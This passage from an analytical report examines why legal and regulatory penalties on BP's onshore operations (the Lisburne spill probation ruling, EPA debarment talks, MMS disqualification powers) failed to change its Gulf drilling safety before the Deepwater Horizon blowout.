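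A temperature sensor on the smaller pipe did detect it, and the line registered low-temperature alarms for 165 days. But the alarm was set to "informational", so operators did not have to respond. Around 14 November BP determined that ice or hydrates (ice-like solids of water and gas) had blocked the line.

The pipe then burst much as a household water pipe does in winter. Bailey reported in *Response team finds source of oil leak* that plugs had formed on either side of the weak point, about 1,300 feet apart. As the plugs grew, they squeezed the fluid between them until the steel tore. An operator found the rupture, which was at least two feet long, shortly after 3 a.m. on 29 November 2009.

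Reports of the spill's size differ because some count the whole oily mixture and others count only the oil. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Situation Report* (2009) gave a preliminary estimate of 45,828 gallons for the mixture. Barnes's petition put the oil alone at about 13,000 gallons, and Dittrick (2011), in *Federal judge lifts BP Exploration probation*, put it at 13,500. These figures are roughly consistent, since BP said the line typically carried three parts water to one part oil, which would mean about 11,500 gallons of oil. News reports of a 46,000-gallon oil spill therefore overstated the oil more than threefold. The spill was still one of the North Slope's larger ones, though about a sixteenth the size of the March 2006 spill.

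### The petition and the wait for a hearing

State and EPA investigators had opened criminal inquiries by December 2009, according to Loy's *State, feds investigate spill at North Slope's Lisburne field*. Barnes did not petition the court until 17 November 2010, eleven days before the probation was due to end. She was still in time, because a court can revoke probation after it expires if it issued a summons beforehand (PolicyRisk, *Title 18, §3565*).

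Barnes alleged that BP had broken the ban on new crimes by negligently polluting state land and federal waters. Her evidence was that BP operators had not responded to months of alarms and that BP had suffered a similar rupture in frozen parallel pipelines in 2001. BP drew up measures after the 2001 rupture to prevent another, but acknowledged in its own investigation of the 2009 spill that it had never carried them out.

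BP pleaded not guilty on 20 December 2010, and the hearing then moved from April 2011 to the end of November. Much of the delay came from a side issue. BP disputed that the wetland at the spill site was among the "waters of the United States", which are all that the Clean Water Act covers. *BP probation hearing delayed until fall* (Loy, 2011) reports that prosecutors wanted soil and plant samples and water-flow measurements, which they could get only in the Arctic growing season, from June. A conflict in the judge's calendar added another five weeks. BP then asked for more time to finish its own scientific work (Loy, 2011, *Probation hearing for BP Alaska put off*).

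### Beistline's ruling

Judge Ralph Beistline, who had sentenced BP in 2007, heard seven days of evidence. Prosecutors called the company a "recidivist offender" and the spill "completely predictable and absolutely preventable", according to press coverage quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011). BP answered that the case rested on hindsight. On 27 December 2011 Beistline ruled that the government had not proved criminal negligence even on the balance of the evidence. The table sets out the main disputes as Loy describes them in *Judge rules BP didn’t violate probation*.

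| Dispute | Prosecutors | BP | Beistline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature alarms | They suggested a blockage, and operators failed to act | The larger line masked the freeze-up | Ignoring them was a mistake, but not unreasonable by the industry's standards in 2009 |
| Operators' training | Inadequate | Highly trained staff responded properly | BP's witnesses appeared well qualified |
| Foreseeability | BP could have prevented the rupture | No BP line of this type on the North Slope had ruptured like this | BP could not reasonably have expected it |
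| Response after 14 November | BP did not respond properly | The line burst before BP had finished assessing what to do | BP acted reasonably |

The government also suggested that BP should have fitted a flow monitor, but Beistline found that industry standards did not require one on such a line. He gave little weight to the government's expert, Jan Windhorst, who had never visited the production centre and had no experience with similar facilities. He accepted BP's finding that neither corrosion nor poor maintenance had caused the rupture, and noted that nobody could explain why the flow had slowed. Still, he did not blame officials for bringing the case, since there "clearly were reasons for concern".

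The 2001 rupture is the hardest fact to reconcile with the ruling. If it was as similar to the 2009 rupture as Barnes said, BP had known of the danger for eight years and had already worked out how to reduce it. BP claimed that the 2009 rupture was unprecedented for this type of line, so the two sides apparently disagreed about how similar the events were.

Beistline's test was also lenient for a company on probation. Because the alleged breach was a new crime of negligence, he measured BP against accepted industry practice, as a court might measure any pipeline operator. BP's earlier conviction lowered the standard of proof but did not require BP to be more careful than its competitors. A probation condition that BP carry out the recommendations of its own accident investigations would have required that extra care, and BP had already admitted that it had not followed the recommendations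 from 2001.

The judge told BP that it now knew such a line could freeze and burst, and warned that he "would view the entire matter differently" if a similar spill happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules BP Not Negligent in Alaska Spill* (2012). But he released BP from probation in the same ruling, so if another line burst, prosecutors would have to bring a new criminal case and prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

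### Whether revocation could have come sooner

Nobody petitioned a court to revoke either probation until almost seven months after the blowout. An earlier petition would probably not have led to a ruling before the blowout. The Alaska case took 13 months from petition to ruling. If Barnes had filed the day after the Lisburne spill and the case had moved at the same pace, Beistline would have ruled in January 2011, more than eight months after the blowout. OSHA issued its Texas City notifications on 30 October 2009, less than six months before the blowout, so a court would probably not have ruled in time on a petition based on them either.

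A court could have moved faster on a simpler breach, such as a missed deadline in the probation conditions. The Texas flare order set such deadlines, in phases up to June 2011. In 2008 the state confirmed that BP was on schedule, and the victims did not dispute it. The OSHA settlement had no such deadlines. The flare work may have been easier than the work under that settlement, but its deadlines let everyone tell whether BP was late.

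Threatening BP seems to have achieved more than going to court. BP agreed to the extra pressure-relief audit in 2008 after a warning about its plea deal, and it settled with OSHA seven months after a second warning in January 2010. The second warning cannot fully explain the settlement, because by then BP was also dealing with the Gulf disaster and had a hearing on the citations a week away. Both times BP made concessions only on the refinery, which was all that the Texas City conditions covered.

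## Exclusion from federal contracts and offshore leases

Even with two subsidiaries on probation, BP could sell fuel to the US government and bid for the right to drill in federal waters. EPA could have excluded the whole BP group from federal business, and MMS could have stopped BP from running offshore wells. Neither agency used these powers before the blowout, although an EPA lawyer spent years threatening to exclude BP.

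### Facility bars and company-wide debarment

A conviction under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act automatically makes the facility where the offence happened ineligible for federal contracts. EPA notified BP of such a bar for Prudhoe Bay in February 2008 and for the Texas City refinery in March 2009, according to EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014). These bars did not affect the rest of the company.

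EPA can also choose to debar an entire company. ProPublica's *EPA Officials Weighing Sanctions Against BP's US Operations* (2010) reported that debarring BP would have stopped it from selling fuel to the military and from taking or renewing leases on federal land. In the worst case, the government could also have cancelled BP's existing leases. The leases mattered far more to BP than the military fuel sales. Its US wells, many of them on federal land or in federal waters, brought in about $16 billion a year, while its military fuel business had been worth about $4.6 billion over a decade.

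Debarment is meant to protect the government from contractors it cannot trust, not to punish them. EPA therefore considers how often a company has broken the law, whether there is a pattern, and the company's attitude before and after each incident.

This let EPA consider an unusually broad range of BP's conduct. The judge in the Texas City case had sentenced one subsidiary for one explosion, but a debarment official could consider the refinery, the Alaskan pipelines and the propane fraud together. Even the deferred prosecution over propane counted as a conviction under debarment law. EPA's debarment office was therefore the authority best placed to treat BP's offences as one series and respond more severely each time.

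### Twelve years of negotiation

Jeanne Pascal, an EPA debarment lawyer in Seattle, handled BP's case from 1998 until early 2010. Much of the public account of the negotiations comes from interviews she gave after the blowout, when she was angry with BP and had the benefit of hindsight. But ProPublica obtained emails and letters that support several of her main points.

Companies usually avoid debarment by signing a compliance agreement, and BP signed one after the Endicott conviction. One term required the Alaskan subsidiary's director of health, safety and environment to report directly to the subsidiary's president. In 2003 BP asked to end the agreement early. Workers on the North Slope heard about this and complained, and Pascal refused the request, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Pascal Spills It on BP, Sporkin, and the Disaster in the Gulf* (2010).

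About 35 workers eventually came to Pascal, some with the complaints about corrosion, faked inspection data and retaliation that led to the Vinson & Elkins review of 2004. She took their documents to EPA's criminal investigators and then to the Justice Department. An FBI agent visited the North Slope but found nothing that would support a prosecution. Officials told Pascal they could not step in until there had been a crime or an accident, according to ProPublica's *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010). Pascal lost most of her leverage when the agreement expired in 2005.

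The 2007 conviction over the Prudhoe Bay spill gave EPA another chance, and Pascal began negotiating a second agreement. She wanted BP to:

- move the Alaskan safety director back under the president, after BP had put the post several levels lower
- keep its ombudsman for workers' complaints, the former federal judge Stanley Sporkin, independent of the company
- show receipts for maintenance, because she no longer trusted its progress reports
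- accept extra oversight in the Gulf of Mexico as well as in Texas and Alaska, a demand she had added by 2009

BP refused to move the safety director and wanted to replace Sporkin's office with an ombudsman of its own. It said it had already made far-reaching changes to safety and maintenance, and that EPA could trust its promises. A spokesman for BP in Alaska said the reorganisation had clarified who was in charge, and that it was "wrongheaded" to conclude from an organisation chart that BP had devalued safety. The chart alone may not show that, but BP had promised the disputed reporting line in its first agreement, and EPA had considered it one of the most important reforms BP could make in Alaska.

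The demand about the Gulf went further than either of BP's probations. No one can know what the extra oversight would have found, or whether it would have covered well design.

On 19 January 2010 Pascal and a colleague wrote to BP about its treatment of a man who had exposed unqualified pipeline inspectors. They called the case an example of "why EPA does not trust BP". Pascal had already prepared debarment papers and intended to submit them for signature if BP did not sign an agreement soon. On 21 January she fell at her office and badly injured her shoulder. She retired on 1 March, seven weeks before the blowout.

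Lustgarten (2012), in *Latest Sanction Against BP Goes Beyond Gulf Spill*, wrote that EPA had been close to deciding on a contract ban that January, which is probably an overstatement. Pascal could recommend debarment, but a more senior official had to approve it, and she was still hoping BP would sign. She later said she would have debarred BP immediately if she had concluded, while she had the case, that its culture was corrupt, so she had not reached that conclusion when she left. In May 2010 EPA suspended the talks until it knew more about BP's responsibility for the Gulf spill.

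### The military's need for fuel

Pascal said EPA routinely debarred companies with convictions like BP's, but that BP was different because the Defense Department had an "extreme need" for its fuel. BP was the Pentagon's largest fuel supplier in the 2009 fiscal year, with 11.7% of purchases, according to AFP's *BP remains key Pentagon supplier* (2010). Pascal told Corporate Crime Reporter that the military's fuel-buying office had put BP's share in Iraq at 80%.

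But an email she had from the Defense Logistics Agency, which was responsible for BP's fuel contracts, seems to contradict this. "You could do anything you wanted to BP and we could deal with it," an official there wrote. In the spring of 2009 she showed the email to BP's general counsel, hoping to convince him that the military would not protect the company.

The two accounts may be compatible, because the military could have responded to a debarment by getting an exception to it. Pascal expected it to do so. She said the Pentagon would have kept buying from BP, while EPA would have had no right to audit the company. A compliance agreement would at least have let the government check BP's work.

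This argument was reasonable for fuel but weaker for drilling. An exception for military fuel would not by itself have let BP bid for new leases in the Gulf, where it had much more to lose. The military's needs therefore explain why Pascal preferred an agreement, but they did not make debarment pointless.

### MMS's power to disqualify an operator

The companies that own an offshore lease designate one company, the operator, to run the work. From January 2000 MMS could "disapprove or revoke your designation as operator" if it found a company's performance unacceptable, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What will MMS do if my operating performance is unacceptable?*

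The Minerals Management Service's *Postlease Operations Safety* (1999) set out how the agency meant to use this power:

1. MMS would review every operator's performance at least once a year and recommend improvements.
2. It could put a poor performer on probation. The company would have to submit an improvement plan and could not become the operator of any more leases in the meantime.
3. If performance stayed poor, MMS could disqualify the company at one facility, then across a district, a region or all federal waters.
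4. It could also ask its parent department, Interior, to bar the company from acquiring new leases.

MMS could take these steps in any order. On paper, this was a complete system of graduated sanctions, and it covered the business where the blowout happened. The oil industry had asked MMS to drop the disqualification rule, while environmental groups supported it.

MMS had tried out its scoring on operators' performance in 1997. It rated 34 operators good, 74 acceptable, nine poor and two unacceptable, according to Smith (1998), in *Gulf of Mexico*. MMS would not name the companies and intended to keep the scores secret. There is no public sign that MMS used or considered disqualification against BP before the blowout, but the secrecy makes it hard to rule out that BP scored badly.

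It is less clear whether MMS could have counted BP's violations on land. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *How will MMS determine if my operating performance is unacceptable?* listed accidents, pollution, incidents of noncompliance, civil penalties and failures to meet lease obligations, followed by "any other relevant factors". Nothing in that list excluded a refinery explosion. But MMS had said the rule was meant to improve safety offshore, and the rule applied to the performance of the lessee or operator. In the Gulf, that was not one of the convicted subsidiaries. MMS could probably have treated the record on land as a reason to examine BP's wells more closely, but disqualifying BP's Gulf subsidiary on that record alone would have invited a serious legal challenge.

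BP's offshore record gave regulators reason to watch it closely, but there was no obvious case for disqualifying it here either. Its Thunder Horse platform nearly sank in 2005, and from 2000 to 2009 BP had 23 spills of more than 50 barrels in the Gulf, the most of any company in ProPublica's figures. That was about 26 spills per billion barrels produced, compared with 16 for Shell and 32 for Chevron. BP spilled more oil per barrel produced than either of them, but several small companies did far worse.

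The regulator still judged BP this way after the blowout. In October 2011 Michael Bromwich, who ran the new offshore safety bureau, declined to bar BP from new leases. "They don't have a deeply flawed record offshore," he said (Rascoe, 2011, *BP will not be banned offshore lease sale*). He thought an "administrative death penalty" was inappropriate for one incident. His answer makes sense only if BP's onshore accidents at Texas City and Prudhoe Bay are excluded.

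### The proposals to deny leases

In July 2010, Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, proposed requiring any company seeking an offshore lease or drilling permit to certify that it had a clean enough record over the previous seven years. His *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Miller, 2010) covered pipelines and refineries as well as drilling, and it counted the records of parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and contractors. If a certification turned out to be false, the government would have to cancel the lease or permit.

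Failing any one of the five tests would have been enough to exclude a company. The table applies the tests to BP's record as it stood on the morning of 20 April 2010.

| A company would fail if, in seven years, it had | BP's record | Outcome for BP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths resulting from safety, health or environmental violations | 15 deaths at Texas City | Fail |
| More than $10 million in Clean Water Act penalties | $12 million criminal fine for the Prudhoe Bay spill | Fail |
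| More than $10 million in Clean Air Act penalties | $50 million criminal fine for Texas City | Fail |
| A criminal conviction for death or serious injury | Felony over Texas City, charged as a failure of procedures and warnings | Arguable |
| Willful or repeated workplace violations at over five times the industry's average rate | Hundreds of willful citations, most of them still in dispute | Likely, but depends on how officials calculated the rate |

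If Miller's rule had existed then, BP would have failed it no later than 29 November 2007, when it was sentenced for the Prudhoe Bay spill. BP could not have obtained a new offshore lease or drilling permit between that date and the blowout, more than two years later.

Miller chose his thresholds after the blowout and with BP in mind, which makes that result less impressive. Legislators writing such a rule in 2000 might have chosen very different ones. The rule also had no intermediate steps, so a company with $9 million in Clean Water Act penalties could bid as usual, while one with $11 million could not bid at all. Large companies would reach the fixed limits on deaths and fines more easily than small ones, and a careful operator could lose eligibility because of a contractor's record.

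A House committee approved the amendment on 14 July, and the House passed the wider bill on 30 July, according to Rep. George Miller's *BP Gulf Oil Spill*. The bill never became law. Miller offered an amendment with the same kind of test in May 2011 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2011). A year later, the commission that had investigated the disaster gave Congress a "D" for its response because Congress had still not passed any legislation on the spill, according to *Do We Need a “Death Penalty” for Negligent Oil Companies?* (Khan, 2012).

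### The suspension of 2012 to 2014

EPA finally suspended BP's London parent and 21 subsidiaries from new federal contracts on 28 November 2012, thirteen days after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Gulf disaster. EPA cited a "lack of business integrity" in *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012).

The announcement came hours before a sale of Gulf leases. BP said it had not planned to bid, but an Interior official told Lustgarten that the company could not have won any leases even if it had bid. The government had already granted BP more than 50 new Gulf leases since the spill.

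The suspension applied only to new business, so BP kept its existing leases and contracts. Its chief executive, Bob Dudley, pointed out that BP already held more than 700 blocks in the Gulf. He told a newspaper that "this is not distracting us from what we do", as quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform. But Dudley had reason to reassure investors, and in August 2013 BP considered the suspension serious enough to challenge in a 127-page lawsuit. BP called EPA's decision arbitrary and an abuse of discretion, and complained that EPA had acted while the two sides were negotiating. EPA responded that November by proposing to debar BP outright.

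BP and the EPA settled on 13 March 2014, ending an exclusion that had lasted almost 16 months, and BP dropped its lawsuit. BP became eligible for leases again just before the government offered more than 40 million acres in the Gulf, according to PBS's *Ban lifted, BP can resume work*. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, said the deal let "a corporate felon and repeat offender off the hook" (Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP*).

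EPA did get a lot in return. A single five-year agreement covered the Gulf, Alaskan and refining subsidiaries, and the parent guaranteed that they would comply. If a court revoked the Gulf subsidiary's new probation, BP would also be in material breach of its agreement with EPA. BP had to keep its ethics and compliance staff independent of the operating businesses and forbid retaliation against workers who raised concerns. Pascal had asked for protections of this kind for years. The suspension probably helped EPA get them, though BP had already accepted two monitors and many other conditions in its guilty plea.

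The checks on BP were less strict than they could have been. An independent auditor would review its compliance every year, but both sides expected the auditor to rely mainly on BP's own reports and certifications and the work of the court's monitors. The auditor could ask for more records if these were not enough.

### The harm exclusion can do

The government has to weigh debarment against the harm to people who did nothing wrong. BP had about 23,000 US employees in 2012. It was the largest oil and gas producer in the Gulf, and it paid more than $674 million in federal royalties in 2009. Cancelling its existing leases could have eliminated jobs, reduced public revenue and perhaps raised energy prices. Refusing it new leases would have done much less immediate damage, because its producing wells would have kept operating.

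Disqualifying BP as an operator would have fallen somewhere in between. Under MMS's rule, the lease's owners kept it but had to find another operator. BP's partners would have borne some of the cost and delay, even if they had no say in how BP ran its refineries.

The suspension also tested the worry about military fuel. Nine days after it began, the Defense Logistics Agency authorised fuel purchases at commercial airports where BP's aviation business, Air BP, was the only supplier. In 2013 its staff asked for a further exception to sign a three-year, $17.4 million contract at an airport in Romania. Buying the same fuel there without a contract would have cost about $1.2 million more, according to DLA Energy's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request*. The military did seek exceptions, as Pascal had predicted, but these were for places where it had no other supplier, and the law could allow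 them without readmitting BP to other contracts.

Air BP also illustrates the unfairness of excluding a whole group, because selling jet fuel in Romania had nothing to do with drilling in the Gulf. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *BP Exploration & Production Inc., et al. v. Gina McCarthy* records that business groups asked the court to declare the suspension unlawful. Their objection is strong for a unit like Air BP but weaker for BP's refineries and oilfields, where investigators had traced safety problems at more than one subsidiary to budget pressure from above. Punishing only the subsidiary where the accident happened would have left the source of that pressure unpunished.

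## Why penalties on land did not change drilling in the Gulf

More than three years before the Gulf blowout, investigators told BP that its safety problems went well beyond one refinery unit. BP responded by redesigning how it managed safety across the company. By the day of the blowout, 20 April 2010, very little of the new system had reached the Deepwater Horizon.

### What investigators told BP in 2007

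The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, examined only BP's five US refineries, in Texas, California, Indiana, Ohio and Washington, and not its pipelines or drilling. BP had reduced its injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too, according to the findings that Izundu quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reported that the panel traced the problem to the highest levels of the company.

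The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (March 2007) dealt more with money. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) summarises its findings. BP had set out to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Twenty-three people had died at the site in the 30 years before the explosion. In 2002 BP considered getting rid of the 1950s-era equipment behind the blast but decided not to, partly because of cost pressure and partly because an exemption in EPA's air rules let BP keep it.

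Spending at the refinery rose between 2000 and 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergency capital needs, as Merritt told Congress.

Many of these problems had already appeared in BP's own audits, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). In 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire in less than two weeks. British investigators concluded that the site did not consistently meet the high expectations in BP's group policies. Baker's panel thought BP had missed a chance to make company-wide changes after Grangemouth. The same difficulty in carrying lessons from one BP business to another limited how much Texas City changed drilling in the Gulf.

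The board also criticised OSHA for concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes, CBS News reported. So the regulator had relied on the same misleading measure as the company. OSHA's enforcement director replied that the agency had worked hard to direct its resources where it thought they were needed.

### What BP changed

BP promised on 16 January 2007 to carry out the panel's recommendations. The aim, according to Reliable Plant, was stronger and more uniform process safety at the five refineries. BP's board began to track progress, and an independent expert reported on it each year. The expert found that the refineries had met virtually all of their 2009 milestones on schedule, though much work remained. Also in 2009, OSHA issued its 270 notifications of failure to abate at Texas City. The two verdicts differed so much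 partly because the expert was comparing BP's work with BP's own plans, while OSHA was enforcing the 2005 settlement.

The most promising reform for drilling was a new Operating Management System, a set of company-wide rules for finding and reducing hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes how the system required each business to keep a register of its risks, update it every year and compare its practice with the company's standards. The previous system had included some process safety, but managers had reported to their superiors mainly on injuries.

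BP announced the system in 2006, tried it out in 2007 and began introducing it widely in 2008. That April its chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that the work had begun "across all of BP's operations". BP later reported that it had extended the system to the Gulf of Mexico by December 2009.

No penalty required any of this. The Chemical Safety Board can recommend changes but cannot order them, BP itself had set up Baker's panel, and neither of BP's probations set terms for drilling in the Gulf. BP could therefore choose how quickly to introduce the system and which businesses to start with. Its Gulf drilling teams adopted it late, and one employee told the board that they had "just started" with it in 2010.

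### How far the reforms reached the rig

BP hired the Deepwater Horizon and most of its crew from Transocean, the world's largest operator of offshore rigs. In early 2010 BP owned only one drilling rig in the Gulf, so most of its risk of a blowout there was on contractors' rigs.

BP's engineers listed the risks of the well, called Macondo, in a register. They used a 2001 tool designed to make drilling more efficient, and put the cost of losing control of the well at $1 million to $3 million. That was plausible for abandoning a damaged hole but too low for a blowout. The tool required further precautions against a risk of that size only "where cost beneficial", and BP planned none. BP completed the register in January 2010. That same month, it warned in a draft internal plan that such registers often left out major accidents. Its Gulf business was not due to switch to the company's newer method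 until June.

BP already had a better way to study rare disasters. Since June 2008, its rules had called for estimating how likely each major accident was and how well the safeguards against it worked, with the contractor's help where a contractor did the work. In January 2010, BP named blowouts as one of the two greatest major-accident risks in its Gulf drilling, but it never carried out such a study for the Deepwater Horizon or any other contracted rig.

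BP's contract with Transocean did not fill the gap. When the companies amended its safety terms in September 2009, they used the old safety programme instead of the new system that had replaced it. The amendment required some tools for analysing major hazards, but only from September 2010. The companies also had a five-page "bridging document" to reconcile their safety systems. Its central table covered six topics, including fall protection, protective equipment, travel and diving, and the document contained almost nothing on preventing a major accident.

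BP's managers had seen the need to agree with contractors on who was responsible for each safeguard against a blowout. In May 2008 the leaders of its Gulf drilling business attended a presentation on how to do this, which Baker's report had partly prompted. The board found little evidence that BP followed up.

BP's own supervisors on Gulf rigs received their first training in the company's 2008 drilling rules on 14 and 15 April 2010, less than a week before the blowout. Those rules required a report whenever oil or gas forced its way into a well, which drillers call a kick. When Macondo had a kick on 8 March, the crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond, and BP opened no formal investigation. One of its supervisors at the well later said he had not known the rules required a report.

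BP gave its managers in the Gulf much clearer targets for cost than for process safety. A former vice-president in charge of the drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009. The vice-president at the time of the blowout had cost targets in his performance contract but none for process safety. Consultants had found the same imbalance in BP's Alaskan business. BP's 2009 safety scorecard for the Gulf gave figures for injuries and spills but not for overdue inspections or completed studies of major accidents, and it had no line for kicks. However, the former vice-president said he had tried to keep his managers from putting cost pressure on the supervisors at the wells.

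No one can know whether the full system would have prevented the blowout, but a joint study of the Deepwater Horizon could have brought a relevant Transocean report to BP's attention. In that report, on well control in 2009, Transocean had identified gas escaping up the pipe to the rig as "the biggest concern". Transocean's advice was to treat every sign of inflow as a kick and to shut the well quickly, which the crew failed to do on 20 April.

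### How the well blew out

The well lay about 50 miles off Louisiana. The crew had finished drilling and was sealing it, so that a production facility could return later to extract the oil. Until then heavy drilling mud had held the oil and gas down by its weight, and the crew needed a sound cement seal at the bottom before removing it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board and the National Commission set out what happened next:

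1. The cement at the bottom of the well did not form a seal. Halliburton, the contractor that supplied it, had prepared cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.
2. The crew replaced some of the mud with seawater and closed off the top of the well, to see whether the cement would hold with less weight above it. The drill pipe and a second line into the well gave conflicting pressures. Fluid that the crew had pumped in ahead of the seawater had probably plugged the second line. BP and Transocean staff misread the results and decided that the cement was sound.
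3. The crew then removed more mud. The only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, a stack of seals and cutting blades on the seabed, and it was open. Oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed.
4. The crew closed the preventer by hand, but gas had already passed it. Mud and gas burst onto the rig two or three minutes after the gas entered the riser, the wide pipe between the preventer and the rig. The crew sent the flow into a separator on board that was far too small for it, and the gas exploded.
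5. The explosion probably triggered an emergency system for cutting the drill pipe and sealing the well. Both of its control units had faulty wiring. One had a flat battery and did nothing. The other probably worked only because a second flat battery cancelled out the effect of the wiring fault. By then pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off centre, so the blades could not close completely.

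The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. A court later put the oil released at about 4 million barrels.

BP, Transocean and Halliburton each made some of the decisions that led to the blowout, as the table shows.

| Failure | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for sealing the well | BP | Drew up the plan without a formal review |
| Instructions for the pressure test | BP | Sent them to the crew on the afternoon of the blowout |
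| Cement | Halliburton | Let the job go ahead, apparently without first getting good test results |
| Reading of the pressure test | BP and Transocean | Accepted a failed test as a success |
| Watching for inflow | Transocean | Monitored the well poorly while removing the mud |
| Handling the gas on the rig | Transocean | Did not send the flow overboard in the first minutes |
| Emergency system on the preventer | Transocean and BP | Relied on routine tests that could not reveal the faults |

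The National Commission held that BP had overall responsibility and, as operator, was best placed to set the safety standard on the rig. It also found that the three companies had made decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. But even with BP removed from the table, serious failures remain in every part of the work except the planning. Nine of the 11 people killed worked for Transocean, which had no part in BP's record on land and had paid none of BP's fines.

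### What the offshore regulator did

MMS had few rules about the decisions that caused the blowout. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the pressure test that the crew misread. Neither the regulations nor the industry's recommended practices called for testing the emergency system on the blowout preventer. An inspector could therefore have found the rig in full compliance while both of the preventer's control units had faulty wiring. Where MMS did find a violation, the law limited the penalty to $35,000 a day. MMS had rarely, if ever, cited contractors, although they shared the legal duty to keep wells under control.

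MMS had known for almost 20 years that its approach might be inadequate. In 1991 it proposed that every offshore operator have a safety management programme, with written procedures, training and accident investigations. Some companies asked it to wait for a voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. MMS waited, helped to write the standard and then asked companies to follow it. In 1996, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it expected many companies to have their programmes fully in place within a year or two. It kept putting off a decision on whether to make the programmes compulsory.

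MMS returned to the idea in 2006, after studying 310 offshore incidents that had killed 13 people and injured 97. Most involved weak hazard analysis, poorly managed changes, badly maintained equipment or faulty operating procedures, and MMS proposed compulsory rules on these four subjects. The industry resisted, and in September 2009 the Offshore Operators Committee, a trade group that included BP, compared the proposal to a hurricane: "Both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from!" It argued that the voluntary programmes worked and that keeping records did not make anyone safer. The proposed rules were still not in force when the blowout happened seven months later.

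MMS also knew less than it could have about near misses. In 1990 a National Research Council committee advised it to look for situations that could lead to accidents and to spend less effort on scattered equipment violations. In 2003 companies still had to report only deaths, serious injuries, fires, explosions and blowouts, and they could report them orally. MMS then proposed requiring written reports on a wider range of incidents, which API opposed.

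Even the wider list covered only offshore events, so MMS would not have learned from these reports what OSHA and EPA had found at BP's refineries and pipelines. Its staff could read about Texas City in the newspapers, but MMS had no routine duty to ask whether a company that neglected relief valves in Texas was also neglecting safeguards in the Gulf. The natural time to ask would have been when MMS considered whether to use its power to disqualify an operator.

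### One company's culture or the whole industry's

Cheryl MacKenzie, who investigated the blowout for the Chemical Safety Board, saw an "eerie resemblance" to the Texas City explosion, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Good evidence supports her comparison. At Texas City, at Prudhoe Bay and in the Gulf, BP judged safety largely by injury rates and pressed its managers to cut costs.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. In November 2003, a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane, which luckily did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine. Oberon Houston, a BP engineer who was on the platform that day and later resigned, told the National Commission that BP pursued savings with "terrifying" ferocity. He said that nobody asked staff to cut corners, but that they often ended up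 doing so.

The commission concluded that the mistakes of BP, Halliburton and Transocean were so systematic that they "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry", according to Process Engineering's *US final report* (2011). API objected to judging a whole industry by a "single incident", Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported.

But the commission had evidence from more than one incident. It listed 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well, and named BP in only five of them. Transocean alone counted 121 well-control events in 2009, on rigs working for 32 operators. In August 2009, the Montara well off Australia blew out after its cement failed. Halliburton had cemented that well too, for an operator other than BP.

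BP's record in the Gulf, which the commission called "reportedly excellent", is weak evidence that the problem was industry-wide. Injury rates at BP's refineries were also improving while their process safety was poor, and blowouts are too rare for a few quiet years to prove much. Five accidents out of 79 is also a rough guide, because the list does not account for how many wells each company drilled or how difficult they were.

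Transocean's practices are more revealing, because BP's history cannot explain them. Transocean asked every worker on the rig to fill in a card each day about safe or unsafe behaviour. This was a reasonable way to notice problems such as missing safety glasses, but it could not detect a wiring fault on the seabed. Transocean had last revised its study of the Deepwater Horizon's major hazards in 2004. It had stricter methods, but told investigators that it did not use them on this rig because US rules did not require them. The board's early findings, presented in 2012, mainly criticised both companies for paying too much attention to personal safety and too little to process safety. Transocean responded that it was gratified that the board had recognised its "commitment to personal safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).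 EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reported that the board found the same imbalance among trade associations and US regulators.

The National Commission's favourite comparison also suggests that regulation made a large difference. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. But a death rate includes deaths from falls and other individual accidents, so it has some of the same weakness as the injury rates that misled BP.

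Some evidence does set BP apart. ExxonMobil introduced a single safety system in 1992, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and its chief executive told the commission that the system guided all employees and contractors worldwide. The chief executive was not a neutral source, but if the claim is accurate, US rules did not stop a company from doing better than they required. BP's own files provide stronger evidence. By 2008 BP had diagnosed the problem, written rules to deal with it and shown its Gulf managers how to involve contractors, but it still drilled Macondo with the older methods.

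The industry's common weaknesses probably explain more of what happened on the night of the blowout, when people from several companies missed the same signs and no rule existed to catch their mistake. BP's own failings better explain why it was no better protected at sea than its competitors, even after paying so much for its accidents on land. Heavier penalties for Texas City might have sped up BP's reforms, but they would not have fixed Transocean's wiring, Halliburton's cement or the gaps in MMS's rules.

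### The rule adopted after the blowout

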